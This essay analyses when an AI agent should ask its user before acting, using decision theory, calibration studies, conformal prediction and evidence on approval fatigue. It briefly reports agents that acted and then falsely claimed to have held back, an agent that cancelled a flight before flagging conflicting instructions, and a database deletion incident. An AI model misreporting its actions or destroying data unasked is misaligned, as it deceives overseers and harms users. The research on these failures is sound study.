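Chad Lee-Stronach has defended the ranking in several works, starting with *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). *Morality Under Risk* (2018) describes an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the faster ride, but the official thinks no amount of enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death, so she compares the options on safety first and uses enjoyment only to break ties. Since every option has some risk, she needs a reason to ignore the smallest risks.

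Lee-Stronach answers that the cut-off should vary with the decision. The official should use the one that, followed as a policy, would produce the best results by her own ranking. Which one that is depends on the stakes, how good her information is, how well she can weigh it and how much time she has. The cut-off is also relative, so she ignores a possibility only if it is far less likely than the most likely one. With an illustrative ratio of 1 to 99, she may ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance that pedestrians will be careless after the change, and so she raises the limit.

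By the example's figures, that decision is slightly worse for safety, since raising the limit has an expected safety loss of 1, compared with 0.9 for keeping it. This difference is obscured because the cut-off excludes the unlikely but much more serious outcome. To justify the policy, the official would have to show that it protects pedestrians better over many decisions.

The designer of an agent would need to show the same for lost records. Under the ranking, time counts only when the risks are equal, so saving the user five hours a day cannot justify ignoring a risk. To be justified, ignoring tiny risks has to reduce the number of records lost, which it might do if a user who receives 300 questions a day would overlook the one that matters. Another of Lee-Stronach's reasons applies less well to software. People need cut-offs partly because they struggle to reason about very small probabilities,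 and Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the objection returns for agents who can handle them. A program can easily compare one in a million with one in a billion, though its estimates of both may be poor.

A relative cut-off also does not settle how to divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of destroying one of 200 live accounts, each equally likely to be lost. If the agent counts losing any account as a single outcome, that outcome passes the 1 to 99 test, so the agent asks. But if it counts the loss of each account separately, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the agent ignores all of them.

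Lee-Stronach replies that a moral theory needs a definite aim, such as protecting each identifiable person from a high risk or preventing any loss, whoever suffers it. Once that aim is fixed, the calculation gives one answer. Fairness may be a reason to consider each person's risk, while a danger spread evenly over a population may be a reason to consider the total risk.

An agent that considers only the risk to each person could make unacceptable decisions. Huemer gives the example of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer choose at random which of ten cities to destroy, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the man. Similarly, an agent certain to delete one randomly chosen account out of 20,000 would expose each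 customer to a risk of only 1 in 20,000. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per customer, it could go ahead without asking, knowing that someone would lose their account. The agent therefore needs to consider the total risk even if it also has a limit for each customer.

### Comparing options instead of applying a fixed limit

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* shows that part of the objection depends on judging each act by itself. In a sufficiently varied world, a theory that prohibits any act whose risk exceeds a fixed limit will permit each act in some series but prohibit the series as a whole. It also treats all risks above the limit alike. If an agent must free up storage at once, cannot reach its user, and can choose between a deletion with a 2% risk of catastrophe and one with a 20% risk, a fixed limit of 1% prohibits both and does not favour the safer one.

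A theory that compares the available options can avoid these results. Lee-Stronach proves that the lexicographic rule meets the standards that critics had set, including allowing some risky acts and preferring the less wrongful of two acts that are otherwise equally good. The rule meets them by selecting the option that does best on the higher consideration, even if that option is risky. An agent that follows the rule therefore always has a permitted action. When the user can't be reached and the storage has to be cleared, the agent chooses the deletion with the 2% risk.

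This answers the objection that the rule would prohibit everything, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions. If asking always lowers the risk of catastrophe, asking is the best option on the higher consideration, and the user still spends five hours a day answering. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that, under this rule, even the slightest chance of doing right outweighs the certainty of doing any amount of good.

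### A ceiling on the cost of questions

*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) instead defends the priority with ordinary expected utility. For example, it can be true that we should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, even if a life isn't infinitely valuable, because each further headache prevented may add less value than the one before. If the first counts as 1, the second as ½ and the third as ¼, then no number of headaches adds up to 2, and a life worth 2 outweighs them all. A small chance of saving a life can still be worth less than the certainty of preventing many headaches. In the version in Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 and preventing 10,000 headaches is worth about 5, so a donation with a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1.

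For the test accounts, this approach would cap the total cost of questions at $500,000, the value of the records. Suppose the first question costs $1 and each later one counts for slightly less, so that the total never exceeds the cap. The agent should then ask any number of questions to prevent a loss that is certain. If the chance of loss is only one in a million, the agent may delete the records without asking, as it may under the single-threshold rule. The designer keeps the ranking for certain losses without making the agent ask about every trivial risk.

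An agent that faces the same choice a million times can do worse by judging each case separately than by always asking. Taken alone, a question about a deletion costs $1 and prevents an expected loss of 50 cents, so the agent deletes without asking. Over a million deletions, the expected loss is $500,000. But if each further question costs steadily less as the total approaches the ceiling, asking all million questions would cost only about $432,000.

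Lee-Stronach describes the same problem with a donor who gives $1,000 to prevent headaches and then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already prevented count, preventing more has little value, so the donor should switch to a life-saving charity. If they do not count, the donor should pay to prevent headaches again. The theory needs a rule for whether past acts affect the value of new ones.

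Neither choice suits an agent very well. If old questions count, each new one counts for less than the last, so an agent will interrupt its users more readily after a million questions. If the count starts again every morning, the total over the years can exceed the value of the records, which the ceiling was meant to prevent. Martin Smith objects to diminishing values of this kind in *How to Model Lexical Priority* because they give different weight to different people's wellbeing. In a company, a full minute would be counted for the employee who received the first question, but only about eight seconds for a colleague who received the millionth.

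### Abnormal losses instead of improbable ones

Martin Smith keeps the lexicographic ranking and the idea of a negligible risk, but argues that probability is the wrong measure of what is negligible. He imagines 10 million identical pills, all painkillers except one, which is deadly. If we may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, we may give a random pill to a friend with a headache. With ten deadly pills, the chance of a death rises to 1 in a million, which seems too high to ignore. But if we treat each deadly pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, and we may ignore all ten. If we treat each painkiller separately too, every possible outcome falls below the cut-off and there is nothing left to calculate. Lee-Stronach's relative cut-off prevents this result, but dividing outcomes more finely can still change which risks we may ignore.

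Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need one, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. Picking a deadly pill at random from a pile would not, because any pill in the pile could have been picked. We may therefore drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, but we may not give the friend a random pill from the pile, even if only one in a billion is deadly.

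An agent following this proposal would look at how a catastrophe could come about. Suppose it is about to delete some records and tested their backup that morning. The records could be lost only if the backup had since failed without warning, which would need a special explanation, so the agent could delete them without asking. Now suppose it relies on a list in which one account in a million has the wrong label. Deleting a mislabelled account would need no special explanation, so the agent must ask, however rare the errors are. This distinction is attractive because it directs questions towards known weaknesses in the process, where the user may be able to help.

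The mistakes that matter most to an ask-or-act rule are harder to classify. A language model can misread an instruction without any identifiable fault in the software. If this counts as normal because such models sometimes misread instructions, the agent must ask before every deletion, but it may go ahead if a misreading after several careful checks counts as abnormal. The proposal gives designers no test for deciding which classification applies.

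The proposal also fails to control the accumulation of small risks. Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, written ab, with a rule for combining two outcomes:

ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y)

This rule prevents anyone from making a normal danger negligible by dividing it into small parts. But it also means that the possibility of at least one of many abnormal dangers occurring is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. Suppose each of 10,000 backups independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and all the failures are equally abnormal. Then "at least one fails" is as abnormal as a single failure, so an agent that may ignore one failure may also ignore a 63% chance that some backup fails. Smith acknowledges that a probable outcome can be negligible under his framework, and he finds this troubling. He replies that the threshold can be stricter when more is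 at stake, and that under his theory people may ignore such risks but don't have to. A designer who adopted his proposal would still need a limit on total probability.

### When asking carries a risk of its own

Lexical utilities can also express the precautionary principle, which usually calls for protection against serious or irreversible harm even without proof that the harm will occur. An agent following this version would ask about any action that might lead to an irreversible loss, even if it had no good evidence that the loss was likely.

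Applied strictly, the precautionary principle would again have the agent asking 300 questions a day. Many versions of the principle avoid this by requiring a plausible or credible threat. But someone then has to decide what counts as credible, and if they do so by setting a minimum probability, the principle has a cut-off with all the problems described above.

Asking can also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Imagine that the disk holding the only copy of the records starts to fail at night. The agent can move the records to another disk at once, with a 2% chance of losing them, or wait for its user to wake up and approve the move, with a 5% chance that the disk fails first. Writing the catastrophe score first and minutes of attention second, as in the earlier lists of two numbers, gives:

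- Moving the records now: (−0.02, 0)
- Asking first: (−0.05, −1)

An agent that follows the ranking moves the records without asking, even though the move might destroy them. If it had a fixed instruction to ask before every risky operation, it would wait. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to consider what happens while it waits for an answer.

### What the agent gives up by asking

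Zero tolerance for risk is absurd in the moral cases because people would have to give up too much. A society that never risked punishing the innocent would have no criminal punishment. Huemer considers a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any number of small improvements to people's lives. With zero tolerance, the donor would give everything to art schools as long as there was some chance of a masterpiece, and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living.

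An agent that asks usually gives up much less. The user spends a minute answering, and the agent then does what the user wanted, so the action is delayed but its benefits are kept. Under the ranking, the agent would give up the action itself only if it were also allowed to refuse, and a designer can rule out refusal by requiring the agent to carry out whatever the user has approved.

The downside of excessive caution is therefore limited, but it isn't trivial. Five hours of questions would take up most of a working day, and many people would be better off doing the work themselves. The comparison also assumes that the user is available and that nothing urgent is waiting. If the user is a nurse with patients waiting, taking up her time may harm someone's health. That harm would then belong in the first column of the ranking, along with the lost records.

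The objection applies almost fully to the outcome-ranking rule, which makes the agent ask about everything and gives it no reason to stop. It is much weaker against an always-ask list, because the list depends on the kind of action instead of the probability of a bad result. In Anthropic's sample of tool uses, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that had to ask only before irreversible actions would ask two or three questions in a day of 300 actions. An agent whose main job is deleting records would ask far more, but its user would know why.

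Huemer sees that this sort of rule is easier to defend, because zero tolerance can be plausible if many actions have no chance of having the prohibited feature. His example is the intention to harm an innocent person, since people might know for certain what they intend. He rejects this defence because the person acting may still be unsure whether the victim is innocent, and so must still decide how much risk to allow.

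A list has a similar weakness when software cannot tell what an action will do, such as clicking an unfamiliar button on a website. The designer then has to choose how likely deletion must be before the agent asks, and small risks can again add up.

The list also avoids the problem of permitting two acts separately but prohibiting them together, at least for actions the software can recognise. The agent must ask about each of two deletions and about the pair. It can't avoid asking by splitting one deletion into a thousand smaller ones, though the designer may want to let the user approve them all at once.

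### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Huemer proposes replacing absolute priority with a large but finite weight. If an action that is sure to violate a reason has weight W against it, then an action with probability p of violating that reason has weight p × W against it. He argues that justice and individual rights can still be so important that only an extreme gain could outweigh them. For an agent, this proposal amounts to the single-threshold rule. Small risks add up correctly under this rule, because the expected loss from two independent actions is the sum of their expected losses.

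But the rule has its own problem with small probabilities. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 1 in 10 billion chance that a formatting mistake in a report will set off a chain of events costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100, so under the rule the agent should ask before it formats the report. Someone could invent a similar story about any action. If the losses in these stories grow faster than their probabilities fall, the most far-fetched story determines what the agent does, and the agent will ask as often as one with zero tolerance for risk. Philosophers call it fanaticism when small probabilities of extreme outcomes dominate a decision in this way, and *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) devotes part of a chapter to the subject.

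Asking also carries remote risks of serious harm. A question might distract a user who is driving and cause a fatal crash, or delay a message that would have prevented a disaster. If the designer has included only the dangers of acting, the agent asks. Adding an equally remote danger of asking could make it act instead, so the decision depends on which remote possibilities the designer happened to think of.

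Making the loss infinite would not turn this rule into a sensible version of the ranking. Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have different chances of killing the patient, from 20% for the first down to a tiny fraction of a percent for the third. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is too, so the three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may choose any of them. Similarly, if an agent treated lost records as infinitely bad, asking and acting would both have an infinite expected loss, because asking still leaves some risk of a mistake. The rule would then give the agent no reason to ask. The lexicographic method avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities themselves.

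A more practical remedy is to set a maximum value for L. If the maximum is $10 billion, a question that costs $1 is never worth asking about a risk below 1 in 10 billion. This is also a cut-off probability, but the designer derives it from the maximum loss and the cost of the question. If no loss can exceed the maximum, the agent ignores only risks whose expected loss is less than the cost of the question. If the true loss could be $1 trillion, the agent counts only a hundredth of it and asks too rarely.

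A designer could also leave out any disaster for which nobody can describe a specific, plausible cause. That would exclude most far-fetched stories, but also accidents that people understand only after they happen. In either case, the agent still has to estimate probabilities too small to check against experience. Even after three million independent deletions without a loss, a company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk per deletion was below about 1 in a million.

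## Checking whether the agent's probabilities are good enough

Under the single-threshold rule, the agent may delete the records without asking only if its error probability is below 1 in 500,000. Someone therefore has to verify that an estimate this small is right. Testing can do this but is very expensive, and the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute.

### How many trials a threshold needs

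Suppose testers give the agent n deletion requests, compare each proposed deletion with what the user wanted, and find no mistakes. If the agent's error probability were q, the chance of finding no mistakes would be (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a side effect.

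| Action | Highest error probability for acting unasked | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A: reformat the report | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| B: email 400 customers | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| C: delete the records | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |

One mistake during the test would raise the requirement for the deletion to about 2.4 million trials.

Trials of agents are expensive. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that each run uses a language model and other programs, and then a person must judge the result. Suppose judging one trial costs K in attention, the same as answering one question. The test needs 3L/K trials, so it costs 3L, three times the loss it guards against. For the deletion that is $1.5 million, which would also pay for a question before each of 1.5 million real deletions. The test recovers its cost only if the agent then makes at least that many deletions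 without asking. For the emails, the same calculation gives $6,000, or 100 hours of checking, which a company that sends many such emails might accept.

A run of trials with no recorded harm also proves little if the testers check for the wrong thing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers searched for harm. A tester who checks only that the deleted accounts were created before the system change would miss every case in which the user meant something else by "old". The trials must also resemble real requests, and a new version of the model may behave differently enough that testers have to restart the count.

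Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper in NASA's archive, concludes that statistical testing of such software would take an impractically large number of tests. It also argues that no experiment can justify assuming that separate checks fail independently at very low failure rates. Under that assumption, if three checks each miss one mistake in 100, all three would miss only one in a million.

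Researchers can estimate the probability of some rare failures with fewer trials. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered language models to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for how likely the original model was to give each answer. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain repetition needed. A similar saving would cut the trials for the deletion to 75,000 at best. But their method relies on an automatic judge to identify harmful answers, and such a judge cannot identify an unwanted deletion without information about what the user wanted. Harmless rewordings of a request could also shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a result for "clear out the old accounts" may not hold for "tidy up the old accounts". *Forecasting Rare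 Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to the scale of real use, assuming that future requests resemble past ones.

### What an agent's confidence is worth

If testing can't provide the probability, a designer might use the agent's own estimate. An agent's estimates are calibrated if, for example, the actions it estimates have a 95% chance of being right are right 95% of the time.

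*Value of Information* checked its agent's probabilities by comparing the probability the model gave its top guess with how often that guess was right, because the correct probability for each possible answer was unknown. The two matched reasonably well for guessing animals but less well for diagnosing illnesses, the task with ten times as much at stake. This check doesn't cover how the model divides the remaining probability. A model may be right to give "hide the accounts" 70% and still divide the other 30% badly between "close" and "delete". The method still performed well in most conditions, but the games never needed very small probabilities. The smallest K/L, with the lowest penalty for asking and the most valuable diagnosis, was 1 in 1,000.

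Agents that do longer tasks are badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
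| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, only about 20% of the solutions worked. These figures concern whether an agent could solve a hard problem, not whether it understood its user, and later models may be better at both. But an agent this overconfident is far from being able to reliably estimate a probability as small as 1 in 500,000.

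Designers can correct overconfidence by recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate of past cases given the same probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all three methods it compared were overconfident. It concluded that their scores can rank cases but cannot serve as probabilities without recalibration. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, recalibration cut GPT's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. The corrected estimates would still have been little use for deciding when to ask, because GPT rated a working solution above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its corrected estimates must therefore have been close to 35% for most tasks. Recalibration also needs past mistakes, so correcting an estimate of 1 in 500,000 would take as many trials as measuring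 the probability directly.

Gathering more evidence does not reliably improve an agent's probabilities. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search, which return noisy information, systematically make agents overconfident. Asking another model for a second opinion can fail too. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models, before the work began, to estimate whether the agent would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Multiplying the models' error rates as though they were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance that all three were wrong.

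Even when an agent's estimates are right for each step of a long task, its estimate for the whole task can be wrong. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is about 90%. If the mistakes all come from one misreading, that chance is 99%. The step estimates are equally well calibrated in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors in real runs were linked from step to step. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when an agent may be about to do something permanent.

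### The weakest piece of evidence

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* derives a limit on confidence, which it calls the evidence bound, from its three conditions for a correct action. If α, σ and γ are the probabilities that the speaker was addressing the agent, had the authority to give the order and was heard correctly, the probability p that all three hold cannot exceed the smallest of them:

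p ≤ min(α, σ, γ)

The bound holds whether or not the three conditions are independent. It also applies to the test accounts, where the agent has to understand "old", "test" and "clear out". If the agent is 99% sure what "old" means, it cannot be more than 99% sure that the deletion is right, however carefully it checks the other two terms. The overall error probability is at least the largest of the three terms' error probabilities and at most their sum. To guarantee an overall error probability below 1 in 500,000 without assuming independence, a designer could require one below 1 in 1.5 million for each term.

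### Whether agents hold back when they should

An agent might be bad at stating probabilities and still stop at the right moments. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests when agents stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or two conflicting records, that makes going ahead a mistake, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

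The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back. Each model attempted each task only once. Half the tasks contained a deliberate trap, so the failure rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work.

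The stakes made almost no difference to how often the models held back. Among tasks where they should have held back, they did so in 58.5% of those that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. An agent following q* = K/L would hold back more often before making a change, because a wrong change usually does more harm than a wrong report.

Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks where agents should have held back, they took the action or delivered the report and then claimed to have refrained. When a problem came to light during the work, 74% of the agents' mistakes occurred after a tool had already returned the warning sign. A rule triggered by the agent's own doubt would not have caught those mistakes.

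### What follows if small estimates cannot be trusted

Let q_min be the smallest error probability that anyone has good reason to trust, and suppose the agent treats every lower estimate as q_min. The expected loss from acting is then at least q_min × L, so the single-threshold rule always asks when

L > K/q_min

If q_min is 1 in 1,000 and a question costs $1, the agent asks before any action that could lose more than $1,000. It always asks about the emails and the deletion, however sure it is, but whether it asks about the report still depends on its estimate. The emails and the deletion are in effect on an always-ask list, even though nobody has treated losing records as infinitely worse than taking a minute of the user's attention.

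A defender of expected loss may object that the rule should use the agent's best estimate rather than a cautious limit. But a best estimate has to include the chance that the agent's reasoning is flawed. Call that chance h, and let q_flawed be the error probability when the reasoning is flawed and q_sound when it isn't. Then

q = (1 − h) × q_sound + h × q_flawed

Suppose the agent has checked every creation date and calculates a 1 in a million chance of error, but there is a 2% chance that it has misunderstood the task in a way its checks can't detect. If such misunderstandings lead to a wrong deletion 5% of the time, q is about 1 in 1,000. Further checks of the same kind reduce q_sound, which was already negligible, and leave q almost unchanged. To delete the records without asking, the agent would need h to be below about 1 in 50,000.

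Testing can lower the floor. After n error-free trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, which supports acting without asking when the possible loss is at most nK/3. With K at $1, 3,000 trials are enough for a $1,000 loss and 30,000 for a $10,000 loss. The 95% limit is cautious. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 1/n after the same trials, and would need roughly 500,000 trials for the deletion instead of 1.5 million. Most companies would keep the deletion on their lists either way.

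With a list derived this way, unlike a strict ranking, the agent can skip the question if asking costs enough. At the floor of 1 in 1,000, deleting the records has an expected loss of $500. If reaching the user meant missing a deadline worth $600, the agent should delete without asking, whereas a strict ranking would still require the question. A loss can also be removed from the list when it becomes smaller, for example because the company starts keeping backups.

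*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* simulated overconfidence by inflating the agent's confidence that it had heard correctly, so that 50% became 76%. Rules that ignored the risk of the action then took wrong high-risk actions at a rate of about 7%, compared with at most 0.3% for rules that accounted for risk and had been calibrated or tuned. An untuned, hand-written rule that accounted for risk did no better than the rules that ignored it, at 7.4%. Accounting for risk therefore helps only if the rule requires enough certainty before a high-risk action.

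### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee without needing calibrated confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help. For example, a robot might be told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Its language model lists possible actions and scores each. The researchers had already collected 400 scenarios with known correct actions and used them to find a cut-off score that the correct action nearly always reached. The robot keeps every action that reaches the cut-off, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks.

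The designer chooses a failure rate, ε, and KnowNo completes the task in at least 1 − ε of new scenarios, provided that they come from the same source as the 400 calibration scenarios and that people answer correctly. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, though the robot will then ask more often than necessary. KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

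The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it doesn't limit failures in any particular kind of scenario. Suppose an office agent has a guaranteed success rate of 99% and receives 1,000 requests, 990 for reports and ten for permanent deletions. The guarantee allows ten failures on average, and all ten could be deletions. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) describes a later method that also lets the user set a reliability level. It cut computing costs by up to 30% on a question-answering test, but its reliability is averaged over questions, so it has the same limitation.

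A company could calibrate on deletions alone so that the guarantee covered them, but it would then face the same shortage of trials. Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that their 400 scenarios were not a lucky sample. Their formula implies that, with so few scenarios, the highest success rate they could guarantee without always asking is about 98.9%. For a stricter target, the cut-off has to admit every action on the robot's list, so the robot asks every time. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 in 500,000 for deletions would take about 2.3 million labelled examples. With fewer, the conformal method also always asks before deleting.

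### When the list is wrong

An always-ask list doesn't need an error probability, but it needs the right label on each action. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 irreversible deletions. Each has a 5% chance of being a mistake that would lose $500,000, and 2% of them (an invented figure) are mislabeled "reversible". Assume again that the user's answer always prevents a mistake.

| Rule | Questions | Expected number of catastrophes | Expected loss |
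|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 50 | $25 million |
| List with 2% of deletions mislabelled | 980 | 1 | $500,000 |
| List with every label correct | 1,000 | 0 | $0 |

The imperfect list prevents 49 of the 50 catastrophes but still leaves an average risk of 1 in 1,000 per deletion, which is 500 times the threshold for acting unasked. To meet that threshold, the list could mislabel no more than 1 deletion in 25,000. A designer who criticises the single-threshold rule for relying on tiny probabilities therefore has to show that the labels are this accurate.

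Wrong labels also make the single-threshold rule fail. If the agent mistakes a permanent deletion for a reversible change with a loss of $10, it calculates an expected loss of 50 cents and goes ahead. The threshold rule needs a good estimate of q and a roughly correct L, while the list needs only the correct label. The recorded tests in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* took their labels from a fixed table that classed payments, messages and device control as high-risk and requests for information as low-risk.

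Labels are usually easier to check than probabilities because a developer can often inspect the tools directly. The 42 simulated environments that Liu and colleagues built had 541 tools, of which 176 could change anything. The median environment had 12 tools, and one person could read their documentation in an afternoon. By the rule of three, a tester who instead sampled actions at random would need 75,000 labels, all correct, to show that fewer than 1 in 25,000 were wrong. Inspection works when a tool always does the same thing. It is much less reliable for a button on an unfamiliar web page, or for a routine database command that occasionally destroys live data, as in the Replit incident.

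Labelling mistakes also tend to come in groups. If the 2% of deletions that are mislabelled all go through one tool, the agent will never ask before using that tool until someone corrects its label. That one correction would fix all of the mistakes, whereas finding out why a model's confidence estimates are wrong is much harder.

The opposite mistake, labelling a reversible action "irreversible", wastes the user's attention. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, 1,000 irreversible actions come with 124,000 others. Mislabelling 2% of the others would add 2,480 needless questions, far more than the 980 useful ones. At $1 each, the needless questions would still cost much less than one lost set of records. With a 5% chance of error and a loss of $500,000, an action belongs on the list if there is more than a 1 in 25,000 chance that it is irreversible. A developer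 can be sure enough to leave an action off the list if it uses a database login that has no permission to delete anything, but not if it involves clicking an unfamiliar button.

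## Counting what repeated questions do to the answers

Even when every dangerous action is labeled correctly, the user still has to read the question and notice the mistake. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that asking the user always stops a wrong action. The catch rate, r, is the share of wrong actions that asking the user stops, and it can fall when people get too many questions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Researchers call this approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core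 vulnerability.

### What Anthropic's testers approved

Anthropic measured a catch rate in a study it published in August 2026, when it made automated checks the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

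Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 5% is less certain because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command that late. People who click without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain some of the decline.

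In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% in March. A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably harmless. If users never refuse a correct action, a 3% refusal rate could mean that the agent is wrong 3% of the time and users catch every mistake, or that it is wrong 22% of the time and they catch 13.6% of its mistakes.

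The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in ordinary language, so people probably read them. But users may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems either.

Anthropic found serious, unrequested harms in flagged sessions with manual approval, which suggests that people miss harmful actions on real projects too. The share they catch can't be calculated from these findings, because Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions users refused.

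The tester study has limits. Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than owners. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if careful reviewers do much better than these testers did.

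The study tested permission prompts, not clarifying questions. A user can approve a command without reading it, but can't answer "Should I hide these accounts or delete them?" by clicking "yes". The user also knows what they meant, while a tester has to recognise a dangerous command. Both differences suggest that users would catch more mistakes when answering clarifying questions, though nobody in the study answered one. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a deletion based on a misreading of "old" may look normal.

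### The threshold with a catch rate

If a question stops only a share r of mistakes, asking costs K and still leaves an expected loss of (1 − r)qL. Acting without asking has an expected loss of qL. Asking is therefore cheaper when

qrL > K

and the threshold becomes

q* = K/(rL)

With a question at $1, the test accounts give these thresholds:

| Action | r = 100% | r = 17% | r = 13.6% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
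| A: reformat the report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 1.4 | Never ask |
| B: email 400 customers | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 272 | 1 in 100 |
| C: delete the records | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

At a 5% error probability, the agent should still ask about the emails and the deletion at every catch rate in the table, but asking protects much less than it seemed to. At r = 13.6%, asking about the deletion prevents an expected loss of $3,400 and leaves $21,600. A designer who treats the risk as dealt with because the agent asks first has removed only about a seventh of it.

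A low catch rate also reduces the number of actions the agent always asks about. If the agent treats no error probability as lower than 1 in 1,000, the loss above which it always asks rises from $1,000 to about $7,350 at r = 13.6%. The agent still always asks about the deletion, but whether it asks about the emails now depends on its estimate of q.

These thresholds keep K at $1, although clicking without reading takes far less than a minute. Suppose a click takes three seconds, worth five cents, and catches 5% of mistakes. K/r is then $1, the same as for a one-minute question that always works, so the threshold doesn't move. The formula evaluates each question separately, so unread questions seem worthwhile because they take little time and catch a few mistakes. It leaves out how each question affects the user's attention to the next one.

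### Evidence from drug alerts

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses, allergies and drug combinations, and doctors can usually override a warning with a click. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint which has not been peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated that doctors override 79.8% of warnings about drug combinations. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put the figure at 90%.

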